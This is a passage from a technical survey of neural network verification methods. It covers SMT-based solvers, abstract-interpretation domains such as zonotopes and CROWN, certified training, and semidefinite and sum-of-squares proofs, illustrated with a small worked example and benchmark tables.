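| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 2 to 93 s |

They attribute the SMT solvers' results to exact arithmetic and the lack of direct support for ReLUs. Gurobi was fast when it could avoid splitting but timed out otherwise.

The comparison puts mixed-integer programming at an unfair disadvantage because the Gurobi encoding used one very large constant for every neuron instead of computed bounds. Tjeng and colleagues later showed that speed depends heavily on those bounds. All eight queries also had solutions, so the test measured how quickly the solvers find an input, not how quickly they prove that none exists.

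The main experiment checked ten properties of the kind a certifier might want:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and slow: score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 h |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 h |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 7.8 h |
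| Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 3.5 h |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 h |
| Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 h |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 h |
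| Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 h |
| Intruder far away, on another network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 h |

The 35 violations were acceptable behaviour, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The violation after "weak left" was a real fault. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy between the network and the original lookup table, and this violation confirmed it. The developers planned to retrain the network.

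Each network had 300 ReLUs, but for every property, the maximum number of splits in force at once, averaged over the networks tested, was 69 or lower. Even so, proving one property of one small network could take two days. The property that timed out covers nearly the whole input range, where bounds are loosest. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once. This requires putting two copies of the network in the same formula, and they succeeded only on small networks.

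### Marabou 2.0: one measure of all the faults

Marabou began as a reimplementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that no longer uses Reluplex's repair procedure by default. Reluplex fixes one ReLU's input-output pair at a time, and each repair can break another pair. Marabou 2.0 instead tries to reduce the sum of all the ReLUs' faults to 0, using a version of the sum-of-infeasibilities method from convex optimisation.

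The solver enforces a linear relaxation throughout the search, so h is never below ReLU(z). A neuron's fault is then the smaller of h and h − z. The sum of these faults isn't linear, so the solver picks one of the two terms for each neuron, minimises the resulting linear sum, changes some of its picks at random and repeats.

In the small network, the input (1, 1) with h1 = 2 and h2 = 0.5 satisfies the relaxation and gives y = 2.5. The first ReLU is correct, but the second should output 0, so the total fault is 0.5. No other point with y ≥ 2.5 has a smaller total fault, because the true output never exceeds 2. A random search cannot prove this, so the solver still has to split, starting with the neuron that has the largest effect on the sum.

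At every new step of the search, Marabou 2.0 computes linear bounds through the network layer by layer and gives the solver any that are tighter than before. It also represents a split as a change to a variable's bound instead of as a new equation, which more than halved the running time of its simplex engine. In a test on 745 problems, it was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory use fell from 604 megabytes to 57.

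A formula can also describe several consecutive runs of a network. To check whether a navigation network could trap a robot in an endless loop, researchers put k copies of the network into one formula, linked them with equations for the robot's movement, and required the last state to equal the first. Marabou found loops that gradient-based searches had missed, and the researchers have since observed such loops on the real robot.

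### NeuralSAT: learning from failed cases

Marabou's developers were still adding full clause learning at the time of version 2.0, whereas Duong and colleagues built their verifier, NeuralSAT, around it. NeuralSAT represents each neuron's state with a true/false variable, and a SAT engine searches over these variables. For each partial assignment, the theory solver first runs a linear program that includes only the neurons with fixed states. It then computes linear bounds on the output with all neurons included. If either step rules out a violation, the SAT engine learns a clause. The bounds may also show that an undecided neuron can have only one state, which the SAT engine then treats as forced.

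NeuralSAT restarts its search after 300 search steps or 50 seconds, up to three times. Each restart changes the order of the splits but keeps the learned clauses. Duong and colleagues tested this on 60 difficult robustness problems for CIFAR-10 networks with 9,000 to 49,000 neurons. With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, NeuralSAT solved 38 without restarts and 58 with them, a gain of 53%. Both versions learned clauses, so the gain reflects restarts combined with learned clauses, and the test does not isolate the effect of learning.

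On the largest network in the wider study, with 62,464 neurons, the average learned clause involved 16 neurons. Duong and colleagues point out that such a clause excludes 2^62,448 combinations of states; branch and bound excludes the same number when it closes a case after 16 splits. A clause saves work only if the same combination would have come up again elsewhere in the search. The branch-and-bound tool α,β-CROWN, which learned no clauses, solved all 60 difficult problems.

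NeuralSAT's advantage over the 2021 and 2022 versions of Marabou depended on network size. On the ACAS Xu networks, NeuralSAT and the 2021 version each solved 184 of 186 problems. Neither Marabou version could handle any of the larger image networks. NeuralSAT has since become a leading tool, and Kaulen and colleagues list it second in the 2025 competition.

### How much of the solver is reused?

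SMT-based verifiers reuse parts of existing solvers and their overall search strategy, but not a complete solver, even though the original attraction of translation was that existing solvers could verify the network. Reluplex modified the simplex code from GLPK, an open-source linear-programming package. NeuralSAT uses the standard DPLL(T) design and solves its linear programs with Gurobi. However, the theory solvers are specific to neural networks, and so are the bounds that account for much of the speed.

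Those bounds depend on the order of the layers, which a list of constraints does not record explicitly. When a user supplies only constraints, Marabou 2.0 tries to reconstruct the network from them so it can compute bounds layer by layer.

Some recent designs return to existing solvers once they have this information. Marabou 2.0 has an optional mode that computes the bounds and then gives the whole problem to Gurobi as a mixed-integer program, because the two solvers tend to succeed on different problems. *PICID* (2025) uses a network verifier as the theory solver and connects it to a modern SAT solver, so that it can benefit from improvements in SAT solving without being rewritten. It derives learned clauses from proofs that particular cases are impossible.

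### Formulas with exponentials

A sigmoid is easy to write in a formula that allows exponentials, but simplex cannot process it. General solvers that accept exponentials need other methods, and some answer only up to a small numerical tolerance, an approach known as delta-decidability.

Thirteen years after Pulina and Tacchella's robot-arm experiment, Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina (2023) tested four general solvers without adapting them to networks, in *Leveraging Satisfiability Modulo Theory Solvers for Verification of Neural Networks*. They trained networks on 185 hours of sensor recordings from an electric motor, using ReLU, sigmoid and tanh activations (tanh is an S-shaped curve like the sigmoid, but runs from −1 to 1). The solvers had to check that a small change in the inputs never changes the outputs by more than a set amount. They concluded that the solvers could verify networks with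 exponentials only "to a limited extent".

Specialised tools also approximate the curve, as Pulina and Tacchella did, but they refine the approximation more selectively. Pulina and Tacchella's tool, NeVer, narrowed every step after a spurious counterexample. Marabou 2.0 has a mode for sigmoid and tanh that starts with a loose linear approximation and adds constraints to rule out the spurious counterexample it has just found.

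König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, compared specialised tools in their default settings. The sigmoid part of the study had 600 robustness problems for MNIST networks and 600 for CIFAR-10 networks, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.012. The table counts the problems that at least one of the two tools in each row solved:

| Tools | MNIST: proofs | MNIST: counterexamples | CIFAR-10: proofs | CIFAR-10: counterexamples |
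|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou and VeriNet (ordinary processors) | 544 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB (graphics processors) | 272 | 35 | 66 | 481 |

Marabou and VeriNet, a verifier based on symbolic intervals, solved no problems in common, so the 581 successes on MNIST don't show how reliable either tool is alone. On CIFAR-10, the counterexamples leave at most 119 problems in which the network could be robust, and the tools that run on graphics processors proved robustness in 66 of them.

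## How do abstract domains push whole sets of inputs through a network?

In König's comparison, α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB did best on CIFAR-10. Both tools start by computing bounds on every layer's values and split the problem into cases only when those bounds are too loose. This approach comes from abstract interpretation, which program analysts have used since the 1970s to reason about all possible runs of a program at once. Interval arithmetic is its simplest form.

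### One rule per layer

An abstract domain is a family of shapes that a computer can store compactly, such as boxes. Each kind of layer gets a rule, called an abstract transformer, that takes one shape from the family and returns another. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) states the condition that such a rule must meet. If γ(a) is the set of points inside shape a, then a rule F for a layer f is sound when

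f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F(a)) for every shape a.

In words, the new shape contains every true output of the layer, and possibly other points.

Applying sound rules one layer after another is also sound. Suppose the next layer, g, has a sound rule G. The shape F(a) contains f(x) for every x in a, and G(F(a)) contains g(p) for every point p in F(a), so G(F(a)) contains g(f(x)) for every x in a. Repeating this step for each layer shows that the last shape contains every output the network can produce from the starting set of inputs. If that shape lies inside the allowed region, the property holds. A new network therefore needs a new proof of soundness only if it has a new kind of layer.

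*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman et al., 2018) brought this framework to neural networks, with rules for fully connected and convolutional layers. Its analyser supports several domains, including boxes, zonotopes and general polyhedra, and its precision and speed depend heavily on the domain chosen.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope expresses every quantity as a constant plus multiples of shared noise symbols e1, e2 and so on, each ranging over [−1, 1]. In the small network, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, so z1 = e1 + e2 and z2 = e1 − e2. This step is exact, whereas intervals lose the relationship between z1 and z2.

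A ReLU does lose precision if its neuron is unstable. The rule encloses the ReLU's graph in a band between two parallel lines and adds a new noise symbol for the position within the band. If the lines have slope λ, between 0 and 1, the band's height must be at least the larger of −λl and (1 − λ)u. Those are the values of ReLU(z) − λz at the two ends of the range, and the difference is 0 at z = 0. The two are equal at λ = u/(u − l), which gives the narrowest band:

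h = λz + μ + μe, with μ = −ul / (2(u − l)).

Both neurons of the small network have l = −2 and u = 2, so λ and μ are both 0.5:

```
h1 = 0.5*z1 + 0.5 + 0.5*e3
h2 = 0.5*z2 + 0.5 + 0.5*e4
y  = h1 + h2 = e1 + 1 + 0.5*e3 + 0.5*e4
```

The output therefore lies in [−1, 3]. The e2 terms cancel, which lowers the upper bound to 3, from 4 with interval arithmetic. This bound is still too high to prove that y is at most 2.5, because e3 and e4 can both equal 1 whatever the input. At (1, 0), for example, each neuron outputs 1, but the rule allows 1.5.

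The lower bound is looser than the interval bound of 0 because the band dips below 0 when z is negative. A tool can run both domains and keep the tighter bound on each side, which gives [0, 3] here.

The band comes from DeepZ, which *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduced to replace AI2's slower and less precise rule. DeepZ also handles sigmoid and tanh, and it accounts for floating-point rounding. AI2 cut the zonotope at z = 0, applied the ReLU to each half and enclosed the results in one new zonotope. Another option is to keep the two halves as separate shapes. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) gives a two-input classifier for which one zonotope cannot prove the property but a set of zonotopes can. However, the number of shapes may double at every unstable neuron.

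### Linear bounds

The lines above and below a ReLU need not be parallel. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which bounds each unstable ReLU by

αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle relaxation. For the lower line, CROWN sets α to 1 if u is at least −l and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and the graph.

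CROWN then works backwards from the output. To find an upper bound, it replaces each h that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and each h that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. The result is a linear function of the previous layer's values. The method repeats this until only the inputs are left, and the maximum of a linear function over a box is easy to read off. In the small network,

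y ≤ (0.5·z1 + 1) + (0.5·z2 + 1) = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The linear program in the mixed-integer section gave the same bound, but this calculation needs no solver. CROWN computes l and u for each hidden neuron by treating that neuron as the output. For m layers of n neurons, the running time grows as m²n³. Zhang and his co-authors bounded networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

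Fast-Lin, an earlier method, used the same parallel lines as the zonotope band, whereas CROWN can choose the slope of its lower line. In tests on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 neurons per layer, CROWN proved robustness for distances 26% larger than Fast-Lin did, but took almost twice as long.

The same scheme works for curved activations such as the sigmoid. Where the sigmoid bends downwards, a chord lies below it and any tangent lies above it, and the reverse holds where it bends upwards. If the input range includes both parts, each line meets the curve at one end of the range and is tangent to it on the other side of 0. The proof covers the actual sigmoid without integer variables and takes about 20% longer than for a ReLU network.

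Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An abstract domain for certifying neural networks*, developed a closely related method, DeepPoly, as an abstract domain. It combines polyhedra with intervals by giving each neuron one linear lower bound, one linear upper bound and a range.

The advantage of linear bounds over intervals grows with network depth. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) split networks across two graphics processors using a scheme that replaced the linear bounds on some hidden neurons with intervals. On MNIST networks with 256 neurons per layer, this replacement made no measurable difference with two layers, but it worsened the final lower bound by up to 5.6 with four layers and by up to 792 with six.

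### Curved shapes

A polynomial zonotope allows products and powers of the noise symbols, so its sides can curve. Between −2 and 2, the quadratic 0.5z + 0.25z² + 0.125 never differs from ReLU(z) by more than 0.125. A valid rule is therefore

h = 0.5z + 0.25z² + 0.125 + 0.125e,

which gives a band a quarter as tall as the straight one. In the small network, z1² + z2² = 2·x1² + 2·x2², so

y = x1 + 0.5·x1² + 0.5·x2² + 0.25 + 0.125·e3 + 0.125·e4.

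The largest possible value is exactly 2.5, so this domain proves the property in one pass, without splitting.

The precision takes a lot of computation in deeper networks. A quadratic rule doubles the degree at every layer and the number of terms grows quickly, so a tool has to merge small terms into an error term. Finding the maximum of a polynomial over a box is also hard in general, although it was easy here. Zhang and colleagues also tried quadratic bounds in CROWN, choosing which bounds to make quadratic so that the final optimisation problem stayed convex.

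### Better slopes, and multipliers for the splits

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that richer domains allow more rules, none of which is better than the others in every case. The choice of the lower slope α is an example. In the small network, u equals −l for both neurons, so CROWN sets both slopes to 1 and finds y ≥ z1 + z2 = 2·x1, which can be as low as −2. Setting both slopes to 0 gives y ≥ 0, and 0 is the true minimum.

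*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents α-CROWN, a method that adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent instead of fixing them in advance. Networks are trained with the same kind of procedure. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the tool can stop adjusting at any time and remain sound.

If every l and u stays fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program over the triangles. But α-CROWN can find a tighter bound, because the l and u of later layers depend on the slopes in earlier ones. Improving those slopes also shrinks the later triangles. A linear-programming solver has to treat l and u as constants to keep the problem linear.

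Adjusting the slopes cannot improve the upper bound of 3 in the small network, because that bound depends only on the upper lines, whose slopes are fixed. The tool has to split, and the same two splits as in the mixed-integer program lower the bound to 2.

In general, though, CROWN handles splits worse than a linear program does. For example, in the case x1 + x2 ≥ 0, h1 = z1, and a slope of 0 for the second neuron gives y ≥ x1 + x2. CROWN minimises this bound over the whole square and gets −2 at (−1, −1), which lies outside the case.

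Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, restored the missing constraint with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Within the case, β·z1 is never negative, so subtracting it from a valid lower bound leaves a valid lower bound:

y ≥ z1 − β·z1 = (1 − β)(x1 + x2).

With β = 1, the bound is 0, which is exact. Gradient ascent tunes the multipliers together with the slopes, and again every permitted value gives a sound bound.

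Multipliers also make it possible to detect cases that contain no inputs. For example, two neurons with inputs x1 − 0.5 and −x1 − 0.5 can never both be positive. If the search assumes that they are, giving both the same multiplier β cancels the x1 terms and adds β to the lower bound. Increasing β then raises the bound without limit, which shows that the case is empty. Without multipliers, CROWN can miss such contradictions. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound using CROWN alone is incomplete, so they called a linear-programming solver whenever the search got stuck. Wang and colleagues proved that β-CROWN with splitting is both sound and complete.

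### Why graphics processors suit this method

Back-substitution consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. Every case in the search also goes through the same operations with different numbers, so a tool can stack many cases and bound them together. In the simplex method, by contrast, each pivot depends on the result of the last one, and an SMT solver's next guess depends on the last conflict. Different cases then need different steps, which would leave most of a graphics processor idle. In 2020, Xu and colleagues bounded 200 to 400 cases at a time. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the library underlying α,β-CROWN can now process up to hundreds of thousands in a single pass.

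Wang and colleagues compared complete verifiers on 100 robustness problems for a CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour per problem:

| Method | Average time | Average number of cases | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer solver, random splits | 2,850 s | – | 68% |
| Linear program for each case | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| α-CROWN, linear programs when stuck | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
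| β-CROWN, same splitting rule | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN, better splitting rule | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

The competitors' figures come from earlier publications, so hardware differences may account for part of the gap. Even so, a case took about 2.3 seconds with a linear program and less than half a millisecond with β-CROWN.

Much of the precision comes from splitting. On a small convolutional MNIST network, plain linear bounds proved robustness for 15.8% of 1,000 images, while β-CROWN with splitting proved it for 72.7%. Attacks put the upper limit for any method at 73.2%.

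Computing many quick bounds does not always work better than computing a few slow ones. Liao et al. found networks on which small mixed-integer programs settled far more problems than α,β-CROWN, and Kaulen et al. report that α,β-CROWN itself uses mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks. Graphics memory is also a constraint. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured a peak of 27 gigabytes when bounding a batch of 2,048 inputs for a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. During branch and bound, the separate slopes for each neuron took up more memory than the weights.

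### Shapes that are exact for ReLU networks

A star set contains every point formed by adding multiples of some fixed vectors to a centre, where the multipliers satisfy linear inequalities. At an unstable neuron, an exact analysis cuts the star in two, adding z ≥ 0 to one half and z ≤ 0 to the other, so that the ReLU is linear on each. The small network ends with four stars. Three have outputs that fill [0, 2] and the fourth outputs only 0, so the exact range is [0, 2]. With n unstable neurons, there can be 2^n stars, and bounding each one requires solving linear programs. An approximate version keeps a single star and adds the triangle's inequalities, which gives [0, 3] here.

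Tools therefore use exact star sets only when they need to. NNV starts with random simulations, then tries rough approximations, and runs the exact analysis last. If the property is false, the exact analysis can return the complete set of inputs that violate it, whereas most solvers return only one. Another star-set tool, nnenum, also switches between levels of precision. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN finished first, the zonotope tools PyRAT and CORA finished third and fourth, and the two star-set tools finished fifth and sixth. The ranking partly reflects coverage, since nnenum entered 12 of the 25 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN entered all of them.

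A hybrid zonotope represents a set exactly without listing its pieces. Some of its noise symbols can only be −1 or 1, and linear equations constrain the symbols. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues, 2023) showed that one such set can describe a whole network. According to *zonoLAB* (2023), which presents a toolbox for these sets, each ReLU adds four continuous symbols, one two-valued symbol and three equations. An ACAS Xu network would need 1,205 continuous symbols, 300 two-valued symbols and 900 equations.

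The description is short, but it represents a union of up to 2^300 ordinary pieces, and the verifier still has to check whether any of them touches the forbidden region. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) points out that this check is a mixed-integer program, so the method leaves the hard part to a MILP solver. But the user also gets a set that can be fed into further calculations, such as a model of the aircraft or robot that the network controls.

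### Training networks that are easier to bound

Developers can also change the network to make it easier to verify. Certified training computes bounds on the network's outputs for each training image over all permitted changes to that image. It then combines the lowest score for the correct class with the highest score for every other class, and trains the network to classify the image correctly even in this worst case.

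The best methods for training verifiable networks use plain intervals, although tighter bounds are available. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier research that attributes this to tighter relaxations making the training objective less continuous and harder to optimise. Because intervals alone restrict the network too much, recent methods combine them with adversarial training, which trains the network on the most damaging input changes that an attack can find.

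Melis and colleagues' own method, AD-CERT, trains a network on interval bounds while it also learns to imitate an adversarially trained one. The table compares the two, which have the same seven-layer architecture:

| Images and largest change per pixel | Accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy, AD-CERT | Correct and proved robust, AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 98.5% |
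| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.4% | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7% | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 28.2% |

For the adversarially trained networks, α,β-CROWN verified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. For AD-CERT at 8/255, it verified 35.8% of images, and a strong attack failed on 36.7%, so only about 0.9% remained undecided. However, AD-CERT's ordinary accuracy was 20 percentage points lower than that of the adversarially trained networks. The gap from ordinarily trained networks is probably larger, since adversarial training usually lowers accuracy too.

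AD-CERT gained nine points at 2/255, but at 8/255 it gained only half a point over training on intervals alone, which already gave 35.3% certified accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned old and new methods with equal care and likewise found only marginal gains at the larger distance. They also report that researchers commonly choose their settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on held-out training images, the results on CIFAR-10 were consistently worse, which suggests that published figures are too high.

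Changing the architecture helps more at the larger distance. SortNet, a design whose outputs cannot change by more than its inputs do, reaches 40.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and classifies 54.8% of unaltered images correctly, both higher than AD-CERT. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) leaves CIFAR-10 at 8/255 out of its comparison of ReLU networks because methods like SortNet are clearly ahead there. At 2/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is 56.9%, eight points below AD-CERT's.

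## How does a network become a system of polynomial constraints?

With one pair of lines for each ReLU, the upper bound on the small network's output stays at 3 until the verifier splits the problem into cases. Polynomial constraints can do better because they relate neurons to one another. They also describe a ReLU exactly, without a binary variable or an "or":

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h(h − z) = 0

The equation forces h to be either 0 or z, and the inequalities force it to be the larger of the two. Writing these three conditions for every neuron, with the hidden values as extra variables, describes a whole ReLU network as a semialgebraic set, which is a set defined by polynomial equations and inequalities. The encoding is exact, but the equation is quadratic, so a linear-programming solver cannot handle it.

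### A proof made of squares

The equations for the small network are h1(h1 − x1 − x2) = 0 and h2(h2 − x1 + x2) = 0. Let d = h1 − h2, and recall that y = h1 + h2. Adding the two equations, doubling the result and completing the squares gives

(y − x1)² + (d − x2)² = x1² + x2².

The right-hand side is at most 2, so y − x1 is at most √2 and y is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. This proves that y ≤ 2.5 without splitting on either ReLU. The result is tighter than separate bounds on z1 and z2 would give because it uses the fact that z1² + z2² = 2(x1² + x2²) ≤ 4, so z1 and z2 cannot both be close to 2.

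The proof can also take the form of a single identity:

```
2.5 - y = (1 - x1)
        + 1/3 * (y - x1 - 1.5)^2  +  1/3 * (d - x2)^2
        + 1/3 * (1 - x1^2)  +  1/3 * (1 - x2^2)
        + 1/12
        - 2/3 * [ h1*(h1 - z1) + h2*(h2 - z2) ]
```

Substituting the definitions of y, d, z1 and z2 and expanding shows that both sides are the same polynomial. The bracket is 0 for every input-output pair of the network, and the squared terms are never negative. For inputs in the allowed square, 1 − x1, 1 − x1² and 1 − x2² are also never negative, so 2.5 − y is at least 1/12. This identity is a sum-of-squares certificate, which anyone can check by expanding it, without trusting the program that found it.

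### How a solver finds the squares

Semidefinite programming automates the search for such certificates. Let v be a list of terms, such as (1, x1, x2, h1, h2). A polynomial is a sum of squares of linear combinations of these terms exactly when it equals vᵀQv for some positive semidefinite matrix Q. A symmetric matrix Q is positive semidefinite if wᵀQw is at least 0 for every vector w. Such a matrix factors as LᵀL, so vᵀQv is the sum of the squared entries of Lv.

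A semidefinite program optimises a linear function of a matrix's entries, subject to linear constraints and the requirement that the matrix be positive semidefinite. Matching the coefficients on the two sides of a certificate gives linear equations in the entries of Q and the multipliers (such as 1/3 and −2/3 above). A semidefinite programming solver can therefore search for the smallest c for which c − y has a certificate. Unlike a mixed-integer program, a semidefinite program is convex, and standard methods solve it to a chosen accuracy in polynomial time.

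In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) applied this idea to ReLU networks of any depth and illustrated it with the same small network. Their program has a matrix P with an entry for every product of two terms in v, such as x1·h1. For a real input, P equals vvᵀ, but the relaxation accepts any positive semidefinite matrix that satisfies the constraints.

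P can be read as a table of averages, which explains why the relaxation is inexact. Suppose that x1 = 1 and that x2 is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The true values of h1 are then 2 and 0. The relaxation also allows 1.71 and 0.71, because h1(h1 − z1) is then −0.5 and 0.5, which average 0. If h2 takes the same two values in reverse order, y is 1 + √2 (about 2.41) in both cases, so this is the best bound the relaxation can give.

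For a single ReLU, the triangle relaxation is at least as tight as the semidefinite one. The semidefinite relaxation has an advantage when several neurons share inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for networks with random weights, the gap between the linear and semidefinite bounds is on the order of the square root of the dimension. At the time, adversarially trained MNIST networks had proofs of robustness only to small changes, such as 0.05 per pixel. Raghunathan and colleagues gave the first non-trivial guarantee at 0.1 for a moderately sized network, and Tjeng and colleagues did so with mixed-integer programming at about the same time. The semidefinite bounds were also tighter on networks trained specifically to do well under another relaxation.

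### Tighter relaxations and their cost

The relaxation above is the first level, or order, of the Lasserre hierarchy. At order 2, v also contains every product of two variables, and the multipliers of the inequalities can be sums of squares. Each order gives a bound at least as tight as the one before. For a bounded input set, the bounds converge to the true maximum.

For the small network, some finite order therefore proves y ≤ 2.001, but no order has a certificate for y ≤ 2 itself, a limitation that interval strips shared. At x1 = 1, x2 = −1, h2 = 2 and h1 = t, where t is a small positive number, all the inequalities and the equation for h2 hold, while the equation for h1 is off by t². Every term of a certificate would then be at least 0, except for one that could be negative by at most a fixed multiple of t². But the terms must add up to 2 − y, which equals −t, and once t is small enough,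 −t is further below 0 than any fixed multiple of t² allows.

The matrix grows quickly with the order. With n variables at order r, its side is the binomial coefficient C(n + r, r):

| Variables | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (small network) | 5 | 15 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 501,501 | 167,668,501 |

Storing the order-2 matrix for 1,000 variables would take about 2 terabytes, before any computation.

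Sparsity methods replace the single large matrix with smaller ones, which is possible because most variables never appear in the same constraint. A neuron's three conditions involve only its own output and the outputs of the previous layer. The solver can therefore use one matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers and require the matrices to match on the variables they share. For 1,000 variables arranged in ten layers of 100, each pair has 200 variables, and the side of the largest matrix at order 2 falls from 501,501 to 20,301. That is still too large for standard solvers, so practical tools mostly stay at order 1 and add a few selected constraints.

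### Enclosing curved activations

The graph of tanh is not semialgebraic, but polynomial inequalities can enclose it. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, enclose it with nine quadratic inequalities for inputs between −20 and 20. One of them, 1 − h² ≥ 0, where h is the output, follows from the range of tanh. The other eight come from fitting quadratics to sampled points, which doesn't guarantee that they hold between the samples. The method therefore approximates tanh with piecewise polynomials, bounds the approximation error, and uses sum-of-squares certificates to prove that each inequality holds for every point within that error of the approximation.

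A semidefinite program combines the inequalities for all neurons and computes one bound on the output at a time. Khalife and his co-authors tested this on random tanh networks with 10 to 40 inputs and two to six layers of 16 to 64 neurons, averaging over 100 networks of each size. Replacing the nine inequalities with two generic ones made the output intervals 39% to 95% wider. Compared with the intervals from all nine inequalities, those from the zonotope tool CORA were 10% to 36% wider, and those from α-CROWN were 7.9% narrower on average for layers of 16 neurons but up to 26.6% wider for layers of 64. For the largest networks, with 384 neurons, the semidefinite method took 378 seconds on average and α-CROWN took 22.

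For the ACAS Xu networks, Khalife and colleagues used the exact ReLU conditions, removed neurons whose state was already certain, and added constraints that link up to ten neurons at a time. The table shows the average width of the interval for the "clear of conflict" score over the inputs of the "distant and slow intruder" property, computed without splitting:

| Method | Average width | Average time |
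|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite, ReLU conditions only | 182 | 8.3 s per bound |
| With linked neurons | 128 | 239 s per bound |
| With linked neurons and tighter hidden-layer bounds | 93 | 258 s per bound, plus the tightening |
| NNV | 332 | 5.9 s per network |
| α-CROWN | 373 | 3.1 s per network |
| CORA | 5,242 | 0.16 s per network |

Five scores need ten bounds, so the most precise version takes at least 43 minutes of solver time per network. A tool like α,β-CROWN could split the input set many times in that period, and the test did not compare the methods at equal running times. With splitting, the semidefinite method proved three of the ACAS Xu properties on every network to which they apply, including the "distant and slow" property, on which Reluplex had timed out for four networks. It may take less computation to pass the method's tighter hidden-layer bounds to α-CROWN, whose intervals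 they narrowed by about 33%.

### Proving that a controller is stable

When a network controls a physical system in a closed loop, its output changes the state it receives as its next input. Engineers often want to prove that the system always settles at a resting point. The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which is smallest at the resting point and decreases at every step, as energy does in a system with friction.

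Sum-of-squares methods can search for V. The variables are the current state x, the next state x⁺ and the network's hidden values at both steps. The solver looks for a V such that V(x) − V(x⁺) − ‖x‖² has the same kind of certificate as the one above. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (Korda, 2021) demonstrates the method on systems with up to 50 state variables and on networks with several hundred neurons and up to 30 layers. Korda also points out that no algorithm can decide stability in every case, even for a linear system with a ReLU controller.

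Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification*, avoid approximating smooth activations by changing the activations themselves. Their replacement for softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), satisfies

h(h − z) = c, with h > 0 and c about 0.48.

Setting c to 0 and allowing h = 0 gives the ReLU equation, so the new function is a ReLU with a rounded corner. The paper also describes a replacement for tanh. Both replacements have exact polynomial descriptions, so a controller trained with them can be translated without losing precision.

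A decrease in V does not prove stability on its own. For example, a system in which x doubles at every step is unstable, yet V = (x² − 4)²/5 decreases at every step that starts between −0.5 and 0.5 (except at 0), because V has a peak at 0. Earlier methods avoided such false proofs by allowing only a narrow family of functions V. Detailleur and colleagues instead require a proof that the system never leaves the region under study, which allows many more choices of V and lets the solver enlarge the region directly.

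Their two demonstrations are small. One proves that a mass on a spring settles from any starting point. This system has two state variables and a controller built from two of the new activations. The other uses a ReLU network with two layers of five neurons, plus two neurons that limit its output, trained to imitate a conventional controller. No controller can stabilise that system from every starting point, so the task is to find a region from which it settles. The region found is smaller than the set of states the conventional controller can handle, but it includes some states outside that set.

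### Networks that are polynomials

If the activation is a polynomial, such as z² or z³, the network's output is a polynomial in its inputs. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) uses this to compute the exact distance from an input to the nearest point where the predicted class changes.

With squares in place of ReLUs, for example, the small network computes 2·x1² + 2·x2², and the boundary y = 2 is a circle of radius 1. The line from (0.5, 0) to the nearest boundary point must meet the circle at a right angle. Two points satisfy this condition, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), at distances of 0.5 and 1.5. The robust radius is the smaller distance, 0.5.

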